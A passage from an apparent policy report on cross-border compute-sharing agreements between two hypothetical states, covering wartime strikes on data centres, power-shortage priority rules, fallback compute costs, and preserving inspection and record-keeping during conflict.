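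UNIDIR's view is that any assessment of the military advantage from destroying a data centre must disregard backups, although a defender might argue that the advantage is small because the military can move its work elsewhere within minutes. Even if the site is a lawful target, the attacker must compare the expected harm to civilians with the military advantage. This is difficult because an outsider can't easily tell which hospitals or banks depend on the data centre.

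Host states must also take feasible precautions to protect civilians from attacks. UNIDIR leaves open whether this requires keeping military and civilian computing in separate buildings. An exchange makes the question more urgent because the military using the computing may be another country's. If State A ran military work on its 20,000 accelerators in State B, an enemy of A might have a lawful reason to strike B, even if B were neutral.

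B could forbid military work on the shared machines, or confine it to a separate site far from B's own accelerators and identify it in the monthly records. A ban would be safer for B's civilians, but A's military could still use an ordinary commercial model that runs there. The local technicians should know what the site does, because civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities, and it is uncertain whether maintaining a data centre that serves a military could count as doing so.

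### Whether the Gulf remains a good place to build

Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), written partly in response to the March strikes, describes four dangers for American companies that put frontier clusters abroad. Spies or insiders may steal model weights or sabotage the machines. Local law may compel a company to disclose data. The host may gain leverage over an American company that can't afford to leave. Finally, an enemy may attack the site, which an agreement with the host can't prevent. Underground construction, jamming and air defences are expensive and may not stop repeated attacks by cheap drones or an attack on the power supply.

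Brookings hasn't yet estimated how likely these dangers are, because this is the first paper in a series. Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, funds the project, and Google has data centres overseas. The paper is about which work should go to which country, and it doesn't oppose foreign hosting. A guest could reasonably run customer service in a risky country if it had the same model running elsewhere, but it should not keep the only copy of a frontier model there.

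The Gulf still has what attracted developers before the war: cheap energy, quick permits and governments with money to invest. In parts of the United States, local opposition has led to county-level bans on new data centres. AGSI's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* reported in September that American technology companies were considering moving some of their computing abroad, and that Saudi Arabia and the UAE hoped to attract it.

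The war has, however, made these advantages harder to use. Goldman quotes an insurance broker who said some insurers were unwilling to cover certain data-centre risks and some clients were reconsidering their projects. OpenAI was supposed to be the first tenant of the Abu Dhabi campus but had not signed a lease by mid-September, according to *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article on MSN. Construction has continued, so the Gulf may end up with plenty of buildings and power but fewer foreign tenants than planned.

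### When power or chips run short

In a shortage, the host still has working machines but can't run them all, so it must decide whose work to stop. War makes that choice harder. Experts told Axios that the Pentagon and other American security agencies have little spare capacity to replace lost computing (*Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era*, 2026). A government in that position might want the machines that foreign guests are using.

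The US Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to fill defence orders before others. In April 2026, President Trump used a different part of the Act to issue two determinations to expand the supply of grid equipment and energy infrastructure (Sofi, 2026, *The Political Constraint on America's Data-Center Power Buildout*). They were meant to ease the power shortage rather than to decide who gets power.

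If an exchange agreement doesn't set an order of priority, the host will probably protect its own companies and voters. Suppose a power shortage forces A to switch off 100,000 of the 500,000 accelerators on its soil. The table shows what each state would lose under three rules.

| Rule | B loses | Share of B's compute | A loses | Share of A's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guests stop first | 20,000 | 50% | 80,000 | 16% |
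| Everyone cuts by the same percentage | 4,000 | 10% | 96,000 | 19.2% |
| Guests stop last | 0 | 0% | 100,000 | 20% |

If A cut its guests' compute last instead of cutting everyone's equally, it would lose only 0.8 percent more of its own compute, so it could easily offer this protection. B can't easily do the same for A. If B had to switch off a fifth of the accelerators on its own soil, it would lose 10 percent of its compute under equal cuts and 20 percent if it cut A's last.

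Equal percentage cuts are a reasonable default in a shortage, with essential uses such as hospitals stopping last. The host should also give the joint office its power readings. Otherwise the host could falsely claim a shortage to cut off a guest without the notice and review that a suspension requires.

A chip shortage takes effect more slowly, because installed accelerators keep working. At the earlier failure rate of 0.45 percent a year, only about 450 of 20,000 accelerators would fail in five years. A shortage becomes serious if an attack destroys the whole site, because the guest may then have to wait behind every other buyer for new machines. The agreement should state whether the host must replace destroyed machines and whether the guest gets a share of the host's next delivery.

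### How much B would lose

B uses 20,000 accelerators at home and 20,000 in A. If it loses access to A, its remaining compute depends on the 20,000 it lent to A. The share of its compute that B keeps is

(20,000 + r × 20,000) / 40,000 = (1 + r) / 2

where r is the fraction of the lent machines that B can take back and actually run.

| What happens to the machines in B | Accelerators B can use | Share of its former compute |
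|---|---|---|
| B takes back all 20,000 that it lent | 40,000 | 100% |
| B leaves 1,000 on for A's essential uses | 39,000 | 97.5% |
| A's work stays on all 20,000 | 20,000 | 50% |
| A's supplier disables the 20,000 | 20,000 | 50% |
| The supplier disables every accelerator in B | 0 | 0% |

The exchange is 20,000 for 20,000 in every row. Even so, B may keep everything or nothing, while A would lose at most 4 percent.

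If a missile destroys the site in A, A hasn't broken the agreement, so B may still owe it access to 20,000 accelerators, and A's work might legally stay on B's machines. Each side's obligation should therefore shrink in proportion to what it receives, whatever caused the loss. B would also need time to take its machines back.

Ownership gives B the legal right to take the machines back, but B also needs to be able to operate them. If an American cloud company runs the building, it may hold the administrator passwords and manage the machines with software in another country. A chip supplier can cause trouble even without a remote switch, by withholding repairs, updates and software licences. B could test its independence once a year by disconnecting the building from outside networks and having its own engineers start a job. If they can't, r is close to zero regardless of the contract.

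### Paying for a fallback

B can't afford to duplicate everything it runs in A, but it can protect the services it needs most. The table gives the annual cost of several options at the $2 per accelerator-hour used earlier. These costs exclude staff, data storage and extra software.

| Fallback | Annual cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 accelerators kept free at home | $17.5 million | Too few for large training runs |
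| An open-weight model running on 64 accelerators | $1.1 million | Needs testing and regular replacement |
| 5,000 accelerators at a second host | $88 million | The second host may also cut access |
| Two 72-hour rehearsals on 5,000 accelerators | $1.4 million | A real crisis may affect more systems at once |

Domestic machines are the most dependable option because B can control them directly. It could also rent them out until an emergency.

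Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. The developer of one such model, Kimi K3, advises using at least 64 accelerators, so 1,000 accelerators could run about 15 copies, or fewer if B's chips have less memory than the developer assumed. Anthropic withdrew two of its models in June 2026, but a developer can't withdraw a model that B has already downloaded. B's engineers would still need to check the model for security problems and connect it to hospitals' and ministries' systems before a crisis. If they only store the weights, they may need weeks to get a service running.

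A second host can protect much more work. Ukraine had moved more than 10 petabytes of important data to foreign cloud companies by mid-2022, according to Ali, a columnist for a Trinidad and Tobago newspaper. Moving that much data over a single 10-gigabit-per-second connection would take 93 days, so a guest should copy its data long before it expects to need the copy. The second host should be outside the first host's region and preferably use a different provider, because the same war or foreign order could otherwise stop both.

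A second host may cost more than $88 million. Informa Connect's *Data sovereignty in the Middle East* (2026) notes that running systems under local control requires duplicate tools and local staff, and that public figures for the extra cost in the Gulf are scarce. B could save money by paying only for the right to use the machines in an emergency, but in a regional war many other guests might claim the same machines at once.

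On 1 March, during the Gulf outages, Snowflake told customers who had copies of their data elsewhere to switch to those copies. Customers without copies had fewer choices. In Bahrain, database workloads could not run, move to another region or restore from backups, according to MongoDB's *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026). Each rehearsal should therefore assume that the original site is unreachable, because a plan that starts by copying files from it may fail.

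### Keeping oversight going

A strike can also destroy the records of what the machines did. If a provider kept its logs only on site, they could disappear just as AWS customers' data did. If the provider reported to the joint office monthly, up to a month of records of a guest's work would be lost. The records are small enough to send every day, which would reduce the loss to a day at most. The office should keep an encrypted copy in a third country, far from both data centres.

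Inspectors may have to leave as well. After Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA withdrew its inspectors from the country. It later reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's enriched uranium, meaning it could no longer trace the material from its last checks. Inspectors returning to a damaged data centre would have the same difficulty, because nobody could easily tell whether the attack had destroyed any missing accelerators or someone had taken them.

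While inspectors cannot visit, the agreement could let ordinary services continue but require large training runs to stop after 14 days, just before 20,000 accelerators could reach the European threshold. Developers could save their models and resume later. A government might exaggerate the danger to keep inspectors out, so any suspension of visits should expire after 30 days unless both states renew it.

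The greatest loss of oversight may come when guests move. AWS sensibly urged customers to move their work out of the Middle East, but a provider that accepts many new customers in a hurry has less time to check each one. A forced move can also hide the size of a training run, as deliberate splitting does. If B's laboratory has completed 6 × 10^25 FLOP of a run in A when a war begins and finishes the remaining 4 × 10^25 elsewhere, the new host sees only the second part. The first provider should therefore send the running total to the joint office and the new host. B should choose a second host that has already agreed to keep the same records.

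War also gives companies a reason to hide data centres. The head of an industry body, quoted by Informa Connect, argues that the locations of essential sites should stay as confidential as possible. The UAE is considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Both measures might save lives, but they would make it harder for other countries to find and measure large clusters from satellite images.

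The parties could give the locations only to the joint office, which would send inspectors without publishing the addresses. A leak would still give an enemy a list of targets, and a state already at war might refuse to provide the locations. A and B should therefore register their large sites in peacetime and agree to register, within a fixed period after the fighting ends, any site they build or move to during a war.
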